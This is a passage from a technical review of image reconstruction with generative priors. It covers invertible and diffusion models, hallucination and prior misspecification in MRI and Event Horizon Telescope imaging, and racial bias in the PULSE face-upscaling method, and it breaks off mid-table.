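At a good setting, the method beat BM3D, a standard denoising algorithm, by almost 2 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio. A gain of 2 decibels means a mean squared error about 37% lower. The penalty did not help the ordinary low-dimensional generator, whose accuracy was limited by representation error.

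The same thing can happen in the plane. Suppose the truth is (1, 1), on the 45-degree line, and noise changes the two readings to 1.1 and 0.9. The restricted search returns the nearest point on the line, (1, 1), which removes the noise completely and leaves a measurement error of 0.14. A search over the whole plane returns (1.1, 0.9), which reduces the measurement error, the proxy, to zero but has a true error of 0.14.

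For recovery from few measurements, Asim and colleagues used no penalty. They started the search at z = 0, the most probable latent vector, and relied on gradient descent to find a good fit nearby. The invertible generator beat Lasso and the low-dimensional generators over a wide range of measurement counts, and its accuracy did not level off early as theirs did. But the protection now depends on how the optimizer searches. The S-REC guarantee held for any search that fit the data, whereas here a search without a penalty may do worse from another starting point.

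A theorem for linear generators helps explain why the larger latent space did not ruin the results. Images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. With m noiseless random measurements, the expected squared error of the most probable fit is at least the total variance outside the m most variable directions, and at most m times the total variance outside the top m − 2. Roughly, each measurement lets the method use one more dimension. The expected squared error of a 20-dimensional linear generator is always at least the variance outside its 20 dimensions, even with 700 measurements.

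Kelkar and colleagues warn that the weaker prior can let noise or invented detail into the image. They found that many of an invertible network's latent numbers have little effect on the image, so the learned set can be shrunk again after training by keeping only some of them. The network reproduced 500 test images with an average root-mean-square error of 0.009 when half the numbers were kept, and 0.052 when about 3% were kept. A user can therefore choose the size of the set to suit the data without training a new generator. In undersampled MRI experiments, their method performed about as well as a leading alternative that retrains the generator for each image.

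Invertible generators also require a lot of computation. Asim and colleagues needed about 11 minutes to reconstruct 128 × 128 color images on one graphics processor. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that greater representational power usually requires more computation in both training and reconstruction. It proposes training ordinary generators so that their middle layers are better suited to the search.

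### Searching the middle layers

A generator is a chain of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. In *Intermediate Layer Optimization for Inverse Problems using Deep Generative Models*, Daras, Dean and colleagues (2021) search over the outputs of intermediate layers as well as the latent vector z. They first find the z that best fits the measurements and compute the first layer's output. They then adjust that output directly, which can produce values that no z would, but keep the sum of the absolute changes within a chosen radius. Next, they find the z whose first-layer output is closest to the adjusted one and repeat the process from there, starting later rounds deeper in the network.

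This extends the idea of sparse corrections from pixels to the generator's internal layers. The remaining layers still process the corrected values, so a small change can alter a whole feature of a face instead of scattered pixels.

With 5% to 100% of the pixels visible, the reconstruction error was about half that of searching over z alone. At 100% no information is missing, so the improvement there must come from a larger range or a better search. The evidence is limited because the comparison used five randomly chosen face images and took the best of five hyperparameter settings for each method. Picking the setting with the lowest true error requires the original image, which a real user does not have.

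The larger range also made noise easier to fit. On one noisy photograph, searching over z alone gave 19.9 decibels, and searching the middle layers gave 28.3. The researchers then added fresh random noise to each generated image before comparing it with the photograph, so that the search gained less by reproducing the photograph's particular noise. This raised the score by 1.5 decibels for z alone and by 4.6 for the middle layers. That is only one image, but the difference makes sense, since searching over z alone can barely reproduce noise and so has little to gain from discouraging it.

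There is also a theoretical reason to keep the radius small. In Daras and colleagues' guarantee, the extra freedom increases the number of measurements required, and this increase grows with the square of the radius, all else equal. In practice, when they optimized all of StyleGAN-2's internal noise inputs at once, they got blurry or unrealistic faces, sometimes even while the error against the hidden original was falling.

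### Adapting the weights to one observation

The remedies so far leave the trained network's weights alone. In image-adaptive reconstruction, as Kelkar and colleagues describe it, the user first runs the ordinary search for z, then continues the optimization over z and the weights together:

minimize ‖AG(z; θ) − y‖² over both z and θ,

where θ stands for the weights. This moves the entire range toward the one set of measurements at hand. It can supply features that the original generator lacked, but the number of weights may be far larger than the number of measurements, and nothing in this objective rewards staying close to the original network.

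The remaining restriction comes from the starting point and from stopping early. If the optimization runs to convergence, it fits the noise. The first stage may also need several random restarts to find a good starting point. Asim and colleagues found that their invertible generator outperformed this approach on faces over a wide range of measurement counts.

The deep image prior goes further and works without pretraining. It fits a randomly initialized network to the measurements of a single image. The network's structure makes natural-looking images easier to reach than noise, so the results can be impressive, but this method also ends up fitting noise unless someone stops the fitting early enough.

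### Choosing how much freedom to allow

A user cannot decide how far to relax the restriction from the measurement error alone. A larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so its best fit always has a measurement error at least as low, and a user who relied on this proxy alone would always choose the largest set available. The same problem arises when the proxy is a reward. Widening the set in the earlier example might include the output worth 100, but it would also include outputs whose proxy scores are 40 too high.

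Researchers tune the penalty, radius or stopping time on images whose originals they know, then apply the same settings to new ones. This works if the new cases resemble the old. Daras and colleagues found that their settings mostly carried over between images but not between tasks, such as from filling in missing pixels to sharpening. They tried moving to the next layer whenever the measurement error stopped falling. That worked for the first layers but could produce unrealistic images in deeper ones, where they resorted to very small radii.

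It makes sense to allow the reconstruction more freedom when there is more data. Bora and colleagues recommended larger generators as the number of measurements grows, and the invertible generator achieves something similar without a change of model. Noise and errors in the prior are reasons to allow less freedom. The earlier result that removing latent dimensions never lowers a linear generator's expected error assumed no noise and a correct prior, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which extra freedom did harm.

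### What diffusion models change

Diffusion models assign some probability to every image, so in principle they exclude none. In practice, searching for the right starting noise requires working back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the search can stall.

Zheng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Integrating Intermediate Layer Optimization and Projected Gradient Descent for Solving Inverse Problems*, treat each denoising step as a layer and optimize the steps one at a time, with a sparse correction at each. On one task this took about 150 seconds per image, compared with 925 for DMPlug, an earlier method that optimizes the starting noise through the whole denoising chain.

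They also tested the corrections separately, on 100 low-resolution faces. Adding them raised the basic method's score from 29.23 to 30.81 decibels. A second version, which alternates this search with steps that adjust the image directly, rose from 32.07 to 33.58. Each gain means the squared error fell by about 30%. The corrections alone did not bring the basic method up to the level of DMPlug, which scored 32.38 without any.

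It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from reaching images the model could not otherwise produce. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the corrections keep small errors at one step from accumulating over later steps. If so, the corrections partly compensate for imperfect search.

A diffusion model has a full-sized latent space, but it can still reduce the number of measurements needed, as Lee, Xu and Chi prove for sparse signals. Since such a model can produce almost anything, the reduction has to come from the probabilities it assigns, and a model trained on the wrong images will assign the wrong probabilities.

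## Prior misspecification: detail supplied by the model instead of the data

A generator may be able to produce the right answer and still give it too little probability. This fault is *prior misspecification*, a mismatch between the distribution a model has learned and the distribution of the real cases. In the earlier example, a smudged digit fits a 4 and a 9 equally well, and the generator gives the 9 a probability of two thirds. If a mail scanner uses that generator in a town where people write 4s twice as often as 9s, the probability of a 9 should be one third. Both digits are in the generator's range, so there is no representation error, and both match the visible pixels.

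*NullFlow* (2026) splits an image in a way that shows where this mismatch does its damage:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x.

Here I is the identity, and A† is the pseudo-inverse of A, which maps a set of measurements to the image with the smallest norm that fits them. The first term is the part of the image that the measurements determine, and the second is the part in the null space of A. Without noise, every image that fits the data has the same first part, so the reconstruction method only has to choose the second, which it does using the prior alone.

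Suppose two neighboring pixels have values 0.2 and 0.8, and the only measurement is their average, 0.5. The measured part is (0.5, 0.5) and the null-space part is (−0.3, 0.3). A model trained on images in which the left pixel is usually brighter may return (0.8, 0.2). This answer fits the measurement exactly and looks typical, but the edge is reversed.

Measurements can correct a wrong prior only if they help distinguish the true image from the false one. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two images are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurements are under one image than under the other. If the true image is a thousand times less likely than a false one under the model's prior, ten independent readings that each favor the truth by 2 to 1 are enough to overturn the prior, since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024.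 But if the two images differ only in the null space, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the odds stay at a thousand to one against the truth however often or precisely the same measurements are repeated.

### Visible artifacts and plausible inventions

Researchers call such invented content *hallucination*. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the word only for meaningful-looking content that the reconstruction method adds or amplifies and that is unfaithful to the original, so blur and missing texture do not count. Their Type I hallucinations are visible artifacts, which a viewer can often spot from the reconstruction alone. Type II hallucinations look reasonable, so a viewer needs the original to recognize them as false.

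*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations as "intrinsic" if they contradict the measurements and "extrinsic" if they agree with them, regardless of how they look. The HalluGen program produces both kinds on purpose. To make an extrinsic one, it picks patches of a brain scan and, at each denoising step, pushes them away from the original while keeping the whole image close to the measurements.

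Inside the altered patches, the measurement error, which serves as the proxy, was 0.003, half the 0.006 of an ordinary reconstruction. The true error, measured against the original image, was 0.041, nearly double the ordinary 0.022. Two experts tried to pick out the altered scans from a mixture of intrinsic, extrinsic and ordinary reconstructions and were right 50.5% of the time, close to chance. This is on-set exploitation, but HalluGen needed the original image to steer the reconstruction away from that image. The experiment therefore shows that such answers exist, but not how often an ordinary search returns one.

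Giving the prior more weight should reduce Type I hallucinations, because a half-formed pair of glasses is improbable under a good model of faces, but it does not necessarily make the details more accurate. Suppose the measurements miss a patch whose true brightness is 3, and the model fills it with a value drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0. Values above 5 or below −5 look wrong to a viewer. If the standard deviation is 2, about 1.2% of the values look wrong and 14% are within 1 of the truth. If it is 0.5, practically none look wrong, but only about 3 in 100,000 are within 1 of the truth. If the distribution were centered on 3 instead, narrowing it would reduce both kinds of error.

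Jin and colleagues changed how the prior enters the reconstruction but not the prior's weight, so their experiments do not test this directly. They started from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a standard method that begins with noise and alternates between two steps. The diffusion model produces a slightly cleaner image, and a correction then reduces the measurement error. Jin and colleagues argue that false detail can enter in the first step, before the correction.

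Their method, Robust Prior Update (RPU), checks whether the proposed change is stable. It moves the current image a small distance in the direction opposite to that change, computes the change the model would propose from there, and applies this second change to the unmoved image. The correction step uses the same rule as before.

On 1,000 photographs of faces, each missing a square that covered about a quarter of the picture, RPU raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 19.72 to 20.40 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 14% lower. But the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a batch of images differs statistically from real ones, worsened from 45.4 to 50.4. On two deblurring tasks the gain was only 0.13 decibels, and the Fréchet inception distance again got worse. A user choosing between the methods by realism would have picked the less faithful one on all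 three tasks.

Three readers also compared the two methods' results face by face. Among the faces with a missing square, a majority of readers preferred RPU for 68 and DPS for 6. The paper reports this as a 91.9% preference for RPU, but that figure excludes the 926 faces where neither method won a majority.

The deblurring results show why Type II hallucinations are hard to catch. In 2,000 comparisons without the original, RPU won 9 and DPS won 10. When readers could see the original, RPU won 48 and DPS won 9. Most comparisons were still ties, but readers needed the original to judge nearly all the differences they found. On ImageNet, a much more varied photo collection, readers had no clear preference on any task, even when they could see the original.

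### A black hole and a prior from simulations

In astronomy there may be no original image to compare a reconstruction with. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, observed M87*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87, on four days in April 2017. Each pair of telescopes measures one spatial frequency of the image at a time, and errors at each station corrupt the readings. Analysts cancel many of these errors by combining the signals of three or four telescopes, but many different images still fit the combined data.

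In *When the Prior Is Wrong*, Wang and Bouman (2026) asked whether a diffusion prior trained on physical simulations of the gas and magnetic fields around a black hole had left something out of the images of M87*. Astronomers already suspected extra emission southwest of the bright ring, possibly from a jet, and disagreed about whether the ring is elliptical. Reconstructions under the simulation prior fit the data reasonably well without the extra emission, so the fit alone gave no reason to add it.

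One remedy, called tempering, is to weaken the whole prior by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. In high dimensions, this can move almost all samples away from where samples from the original prior lie. For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, the expected squared length of a sample is d. Tempering with a power of one half makes it 2d, and when d is large almost every sample has a squared length close to 2d. When Wang and Bouman tempered their black hole prior, the samples concentrated at ever higher energies and stopped looking like black holes.

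Their alternative, PIVOT, widens the prior only in directions a scientist names in advance. For the emission question, they added a compact blob of light outside the ring in each simulated image. For the other question, they stretched the image along a random axis. A number a between 0 and 1 sets the strength of either change. At a = 0 the prior is unchanged, and at a = 1 the blob has its maximum brightness or the stretch reaches a ratio of 1.5.

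They then trained a diffusion model on images with every strength of the change, telling it the value of a for most of them and withholding it for the rest. The model thereby learned each version of the prior and also the mixture of all of them. For a new observation, PIVOT draws images from the posterior under the mixture and works out which strengths could have produced them:

p(a | y) ∝ p(a) × the average over those images of p(x | a)/p(x).

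Here p(a) is the prior weight on each strength a, and p(x) is the image's probability under the mixture. If a faint blob makes the observed data more probable, more of the sampled images contain faint blobs, and the corresponding strengths gain weight. A single round of sampling covers every strength, so the reconstruction doesn't need to be repeated for each one.

To see how high a gets without added emission, Wang and Bouman ran PIVOT on 64 simulated observations that had none, using each day's arrangement of telescopes. The average inferred strength for the real M87* was higher than in 96.9% of these simulations on April 5 and 6, 95.3% on April 10 and 89.1% on April 11. On the first two days, two simulated black holes had higher values. Their reconstructions were highly uncertain, with blobs scattered across the image, whereas the blob for M87* appeared to the southwest on all four days.

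The blob's consistent position is probably better evidence than the four percentiles, which come from the same object within a single week, so they are not independent, and none is extreme on its own. The widened prior allowed blobs around the ring, but something in the data repeatedly placed the blob on the same side. The simulation prior may well have suppressed a real feature. Wang and Bouman offer compact emission as one explanation of the mismatch, but a different flaw in the simulations could also explain why the blob improves the fit.

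PIVOT could not determine the shape of the ring because the telescopes do not constrain ellipticity well enough. M87* ranked at the 51.6th, 50th, 87.5th and 73.4th percentiles for ellipticity, well within the ordinary range, but this is not evidence that the ring is circular. Simulated observations with no added stretch often received high values too, and the method overestimated small stretches.

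#### When widening the prior makes things worse

Wang and Bouman also describe a failure that the data cannot reveal. Suppose the measurement reads only the first of two coordinates, the model's expected point is (0, 0), and the true point is (1, −1). If the proposed change moves the expected point along (1, −1), a reading of 1 favors moving it to the true point. If the proposed direction is (1, 1), the same reading favors moving it to (1, 1), which improves the fit just as much but increases the error in the unmeasured coordinate from 1 to 2.

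A third possibility is the direction (0, 1), which lies in the null space. Every strength then fits the reading equally well, so the evidence is flat. PIVOT correctly left the strength undetermined in a test of this case with 1,000 unknowns and 250 measurements. The data can therefore indicate how far to move along a direction that affects the measurements, but knowing that the accompanying change in the null space is right requires other information.

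### How error in the prior reaches the answer

A small error in the prior can grow when the data are informative. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, but a model gives diseased scans a probability of only 0.1%, an error of 0.9 percentage points. If a patient's measurements are 100 times more likely under the diseased image than under the healthy one, the model's prior gives a 9% probability of disease instead of the correct 50%, an error of 41 points.

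Bayes' rule amplifies the error because it divides by the *evidence*, the average probability of the observed data under the prior. The evidence is small here because most patients are healthy and healthy images fit the data badly.

Hosseini and Huang (2026), in *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, prove a general bound of this kind:

distance between the posteriors ≤ C(y) × distance between the priors.

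The distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance between the priors is a root mean square, and the distance between the posteriors is a plain average. The factor C(y) depends on the measurements and grows as the evidence shrinks. If the data are very unlikely under both the true prior and the model, the bound is too loose to be useful, even when the two priors are close.

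The distance between the priors has two sources. The first is bias, the error that would remain even with the best generator in the chosen family, such as networks of a given size. The second is the error from having only N training examples. Its expected size shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the unknown object. In 20 dimensions, halving this error takes about a million times as many examples. The rate allows for distributions that are very hard to learn, and real images may be easier.

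For distributions without a bounded range, Hosseini and Huang cut off everything beyond a radius r, which adds a further bias of at most 2/r times the square of the average length of a posterior draw. A larger radius reduces this bound but increases C.

The relation between the two distances was tested on two-dimensional distributions, measuring only the first coordinate. Across three test shapes, doubling the number of training examples reduced the error in the prior by 18 to 20% and the error in the posterior by 20 to 22%. Improving the prior therefore improved the posterior at about the rate the bound suggests.

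All of these terms assume that the training examples come from the true prior. This assumption fails when a model is trained on simulated black holes, or when it is trained on healthy brains and then applied to a patient with a tumor. The sum then needs another term for the distance between the training population and the real one. More training data of the same kind makes the model match the training population more closely but does not change this term.

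### Brain models and knee scans

Researchers can test MRI reconstruction against a known answer by taking a complete scan, discarding most of its measurements and trying to restore the image. A scanner measures spatial frequencies, and the acceleration factor is the number of measurements in a full scan divided by the number kept. In *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion-type model on 14,539 slices of brain scans and then used it to reconstruct scans of knees and abdomens.

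Jalal and colleagues compared the generative model with *end-to-end networks*, which learn to turn measurements directly into images. These networks learn the training anatomy and the sampling pattern together, while the generative model is trained without measurements. When sampling switched from vertical to horizontal, the generative model kept its accuracy, but one end-to-end network, E2E-VarNet, produced visible artifacts. On abdominal scans, where both anatomy and sampling had changed, E2E-VarNet lost much of its accuracy. Another end-to-end network, MoDL, held up well, as did a sparsity-based method with no training on anatomy. Like the generative method, MoDL gets its estimate of the scanner coils' sensitivity from a separate algorithm, and Jalal and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two networks.

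Knees were the hardest case for every method, partly because the scans were noisy. The generative model still did best at acceleration factors of 2 and 4, and three expert readers ranked its knee images first. In one example, it recovered a torn meniscus at a factor of 4, although the training set contained no knees. Evidently, a model trained on brains also learns features that other tissue shares, such as how edges and smooth regions look, and the scan kept enough measurements of the tear to override whatever was specific to brains.

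Recent studies give a similar picture with different models:

| Source | Change from training | Result for the generative method |
|---|---|---|
| *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) | New anatomy and image contrast | About 2 dB better than total variation, a method that favors smooth regions with sharp edges; also better than two end-to-end networks |
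| *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) | Knee to brain | 1.19 dB better after recalibrating the prior |
| Same | New hospital | 2.06 dB better after recalibrating |
| Same | New anatomy, hospital and scan type | 1.60 dB better after recalibrating |

The last three gains are over DDS, another diffusion method, at an acceleration factor of 8, and correspond to squared errors 24%, 38% and 31% lower. On knee scans like those used in training, the recalibrated method was only slightly better than the others. This suggests that a mismatched prior had made the ordinary diffusion method much less accurate, even where its images were still usable.

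These averages are weak evidence about any single lesion, which may occupy a few hundred pixels out of a hundred thousand. Enforcing the measurements more strictly also only partly solves the problem. *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026) adds a step that makes each reconstruction match the acquired data. With a brain prior on knee scans, the step reduced variation in the measured part across repeated reconstructions by a factor of 3.5 to 7.9 for methods that had enforced the data loosely, and similarity to the true image held steady or improved. However, the brain prior still supplies the null-space part of each knee reconstruction.

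A theorem by Jalal and colleagues also explains some of this robustness. Suppose the model gives a fraction p of its probability to images close to the real ones. With random Gaussian measurements, posterior sampling still succeeds if the number of measurements rises by an amount proportional to log(1/p). Reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of extra measurements. A brain model that almost never produces an abdomen might therefore still reconstruct one.

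The theorem requires measurements that respond to every kind of difference between signals, and MRI measurements may not. Jalal and colleagues give the example of signals with only a few frequencies. A scanner that samples some frequencies at random will usually miss all the active ones and read zero, so its measurements won't move the reconstruction away from the model's usual outputs. For real scans, the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments.

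### Can a user tell that the prior is wrong?

One approach is to reconstruct the same object several times from different measurements and check whether the reconstructions agree. In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) trained a prior only on handwritten zeros and used it to reconstruct all ten digits from simulated CT scans. They scanned each digit ten times, using a random set of angles each time. Reconstructions of zeros changed little between scans, while those of other digits varied more. The difference was clearest with 11 angles, the smallest number tried, where the prior had the most influence. Digits whose reconstructions varied more also tended to be reconstructed less accurately.

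This is useful because it needs neither the original image nor examples from the new population. But the experiment was easier than the hospital setting it represents. With a detector 22 pixels wide, 11 angles give 242 measurements of a 784-pixel image, and ten random sets of angles give 2,420, enough in principle to leave little of the image unmeasured. Kim and Fridovich-Keil propose that a hospital split the measurements from one scan into subsets, which would all miss whatever the full scan misses.

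Another method measures the spread of repeated draws from the posterior given one set of data. Jalal and colleagues found that the spread across 48 reconstructions of the torn knee mapped the actual error well. However, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cautions that such maps are reliable only if the model stays within the true distribution. A wrong prior can cause a low spread as easily as good data can, as with the sharpened model of the hidden patch, whose guesses agreed closely with one another but were nearly all wrong.

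*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) trains a network to predict uncertainty at each pixel. Predicted uncertainty and actual error both rose when the sampling pattern differed from the one used in training, so the predicted uncertainty did reflect this kind of shift.

In *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025) test a prior by randomly splitting a single noisy measurement into two parts. If the noise follows a bell curve of known width, one way to do this is to draw fresh noise from the same curve, add it to one copy of the measurement and subtract it from the other, which makes the errors in the two copies independent. They then reconstruct the image from one copy and check how well it predicts the other. Reconstructions made with a wrong prior tend to predict badly,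 and they report excellent detection of wrong priors in their tests.

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on hallucinations that HalluGen generated deliberately, giving it each reconstruction along with the measurements. They scored it by the probability that it ranked a random hallucinated image above a random clean one, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.91 for hallucinations that contradicted the measurements, 0.77 for those that agreed with them, and 0.73 on the outputs of real restoration programs.

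The classifier had probably learned what HalluGen's invented details tend to look like, which is itself a kind of prior, so the 0.77 doesn't show that a detector can recover information from the null space. The classifier could flag an odd fold in a brain, but it would have no basis for flagging an ordinary fold that the patient doesn't have.

No test based on the measurements can do better for a mismatch that lies wholly in the null space. As before, adding a null-space change v to the true image x* alters no measurement. So any procedure that starts from the measurements, including one that reconstructs many images or splits the data, behaves identically for a patient whose true image is x* and one whose true image is x* + v. If it raises a false alarm for 5% of patients like the first, it correctly raises an alarm for exactly 5% of patients like the second.

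Scanning more patients does not help if the scanner measures all of them in the same way, because two populations can differ in the null space and still produce identical sets of measurements. The methods above work when a mismatch also changes the measured part, as a 7 does when the model expects a 0. Kim and Fridovich-Keil, and Wang and Bouman, acknowledge that their methods cannot detect mismatches that leave the measured part unchanged.

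A measurement that responds to v does help. In the two-pixel example, reading either pixel separately would reveal which way the edge runs. *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems* (2026) holds the reconstruction method fixed and varies only which image rows, CT angles or MRI frequencies the scanner records. The aim is to use a limited number of measurements to capture detail that the model would otherwise have to supply.

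## Choosing the best match or sampling: effects on bias

When many realistic images fit the same measurements, a reconstruction method can either search for the best match or draw a match at random according to the model's probabilities. The two approaches can treat rare kinds of image very differently, even with the same generator and data. This issue became a public controversy in 2020 because of PULSE, a program that sharpens blurry faces.

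### How PULSE finds a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) turns 16 × 16 pixel images into sharp 1024 × 1024 faces. Each input pixel covers 4,096 output pixels, so nearly all the detail lies in the null space and has to come from the prior. The prior was StyleGAN, a face generator trained on photographs from Flickr.

Like the method of Bora and colleagues, PULSE starts from a random latent vector z and adjusts it step by step to reduce the measurement error. In PULSE, this error is the *downscaling loss*, ‖DS(G(z)) − y‖, where DS is the shrinking operation and y is the blurry input. Unlike their method, PULSE rescales z to a fixed length after each step. It takes 100 steps in about five seconds, and the search succeeds if the final loss is below a small tolerance.

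The rescaling keeps the search on a sphere. Each StyleGAN latent vector has 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and almost all such vectors have a length near √512, about 22.6. The penalty λ‖z‖² that Bora and colleagues used pulls z toward zero instead. Probability density is highest there, but the region is so small that random draws almost never land in it. Menon and colleagues therefore fixed the length at its typical value.

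The results looked convincing. In a test at 128 × 128 pixels, 40 raters gave PULSE's faces an average of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs. All the faces also matched their inputs within the tolerance, but Menon and colleagues showed that visibly different faces could shrink to the same input.

### Where the bias came from

*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how PULSE returned a picture of a White man when given a blurry picture of Barack Obama. This is on-set exploitation because the face is realistic and matches the blurry picture but shows the wrong person.

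Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, measured how often PULSE changes a face's apparent race or adds or removes glasses. They generated faces from chosen groups, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, ran PULSE on them and used a classifier to label the results. PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of White faces. It also removed glasses from 89.8% of the faces that had them, but added glasses to only 0.3% of the others.

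The test faces came from StyleGAN2, a successor to PULSE's generator trained on the same photographs, so representation error is unlikely to be the main cause. The classifier may have mislabeled some results, but those errors would have to be very lopsided to explain the gap between 76.4% and 0.5%.

Menon and colleagues considered four explanations:

- **The sphere.** StyleGAN might place people of color in unusual parts of the latent space, which the fixed length would exclude. Changing the sphere's radius did not seem to make a difference.
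- **Failed searches.** The first public version of PULSE returned a face even when it had found no match. If matches were harder to find for people of color, more of their results would be failures. On a more diverse set of photographs, PULSE found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of White faces and 87.0% to 90.2% of faces in the other five groups. The differences were too small to be the main cause, and White faces had the second-lowest rate.
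- **The optimizer.** Suitable faces might exist on the sphere without the search reaching them. In that case, many random starting points should eventually turn them up, but this did not seem to help either.
- **The generator.** StyleGAN produces White faces far more often than others. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 72.6% of its output as White, 13.8% as Asian, 10.1% as Black and 3.4% as Indian.

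They concluded that the generator was the likely source. Tan and colleagues found that training can make such an imbalance worse. For every attribute they tested, the distribution's KL divergence from an even split was higher in StyleGAN2's output than in its training photographs. For Asian versus non-Asian faces, it rose from 0.279 to 0.319.

But an unbalanced generator doesn't fully explain the bias in reconstructions. If a tenth of the generator's faces are Black, something else must determine whether a tenth of the reconstructions are Black or almost none are.

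### The likelier group every time, or one time in five

Suppose that 80% of a model's faces that fit a blurry input belong to group A and 20% to group B. Suppose also that the same proportions hold among real people whose photographs shrink to this input.

A method that always picks the likelier group returns a face from A every time, so it gets the group right for all 80 members of A and wrong for all 20 members of B. Posterior sampling returns a face from A four times in five and from B otherwise, whoever is in the photograph, so it gets the group wrong for 16 of the 80 members of A (20%) and 16 of the 20 members of B (80%).

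So sampling makes 32 errors, compared with 20 for picking the best match. Picking is better if only total errors count, but its output never includes group B.

This can happen for every input. In an example from Jalal and colleagues, 80% of the pictures are of dogs and 20% are of cats, and a cat is only twice as likely as a dog to produce even the most cat-like blur. The odds in favor of a dog start at 4 to 1 and never fall below 2 to 1, so the method with the fewest errors returns a dog for every picture.

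Picking the single most likely image can be worse than picking the most likely group, because it favors a narrow peak over a broad region that contains more probability. In *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) describe a distribution that produces a blank image 1% of the time and varied images the rest of the time. The blank image has the highest peak, so a method that maximizes probability always returns it and is wrong 99% of the time.

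They saw a milder form of this when they used an invertible generator to fill in the hair and background they had removed from photographs of faces. Maximizing always gave the same washed-out picture, whose latent vector had a squared length of 0.007 per dimension, compared with close to 1 for ordinary draws. Sampling gave varied pictures with typical latent vectors.

To sample, they used *Langevin dynamics*, which repeats the update

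x ← x + γ∇log p(x | y) + √(2γ) ξ.

The gradient term moves the image toward higher posterior probability, γ is the step size, and ξ is fresh random noise. The noise keeps the image from settling at a nearby peak, so with small enough steps the image eventually visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, the assumed measurement error was set high at first and gradually reduced, because the image otherwise takes too long to move between regions.

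PULSE falls between choosing the best match and sampling. It starts at random, so different runs can return different faces, but it then reduces the downscaling loss step by step without adding noise. How often it reaches group B depends on which starting points lead there, and that frequency need not equal B's posterior probability.

### What would count as fair?

A common fairness standard in lending is that every group should receive the good outcome, a loan, at the same rate. In reconstruction, the good outcome differs between groups, because each person should get a face from their own group. Jalal and colleagues therefore propose new definitions in their fairness paper, where x* is the true image, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c_i and c_j are groups.

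| Definition | Requirement | In the 80/20 example, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity (RDP) | Pr(x̂ in c_i given x* in c_i) is the same for every group | Fails: 80% for A, 20% for B |
| Proportional representation (PR) | Pr(x̂ in c_i) = Pr(x* in c_i) | Holds: 80 from A, 20 from B |
| Symmetric pairwise error (SPE) | Pr(x̂ in c_i and x* in c_j) = Pr(x̂ in c_j and x* in c_i) | Holds: 16 errors each way |
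| Conditional proportional representation (CPR) | PR holds separately for every set of measurements y | Holds |

CPR implies SPE, and SPE implies PR. Posterior sampling with a correct prior achieves all three for any groups, without needing the groups to be specified. Jalal and colleagues call this property *obliviousness* and prove that no other algorithm achieves CPR obliviously.

RDP conflicts with PR whenever one group makes up more than half of the population and the measurements sometimes confuse it with the others. With two groups, PR requires equal numbers of errors in the two directions, say e each. In the example, the error rates are then e/80 for A and e/20 for B, which are equal, as RDP requires, only if e is zero.

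Giving up PR makes it possible to achieve RDP. For two groups, the method samples from a prior reweighted to give each group a probability of one half. If the blurred image contains no information about group membership, so that the 80/20 split comes entirely from the prior, the method returns a face from each group half the time. Half of A and half of B then get a face from their own group, but the total number of errors rises to 50, and B, with 20% of the people, gets 50% of the faces.

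Reweighting also requires someone to decide what the groups are. Suppose the groups are White, South Asian and East Asian, and a method gets the group right 70% of the time for each but sometimes turns a South Asian face into an East Asian one. If the two Asian groups are merged, those errors no longer count, so the rate for Asians rises above 70% while the rate for White people stays the same. The method satisfied RDP with three groups but doesn't with two. Jalal and colleagues prove that only perfect reconstruction satisfies RDP for every grouping.

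Sampling produces equal numbers of errors for both groups, but a member of the smaller group may care more about the error rate. In the example, that person still has a 20% chance of getting a face from the right group, compared with 80% for a member of the majority. None of the definitions covers image quality, so a method could satisfy them all while producing worse pictures of minorities.

### Cats and dogs

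To test this, Jalal and colleagues trained one StyleGAN2 generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, another on the reverse, and a third on equal numbers. They shrank new photographs to between 1 × 1 and 8 × 8 pixels and reconstructed them with PULSE and with posterior sampling. Each generator's test photographs had the same mix of cats and dogs as its training data, so the prior had roughly the right proportions. They used a classifier to count the reconstructions that showed the wrong species.

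| Test photographs | Input size | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Sampling: cats wrong | Sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 cats, 500 dogs | 1 × 1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 125 cats, 500 dogs | 8 × 8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 × 1 | 0 | 125 | 115 | 96 |
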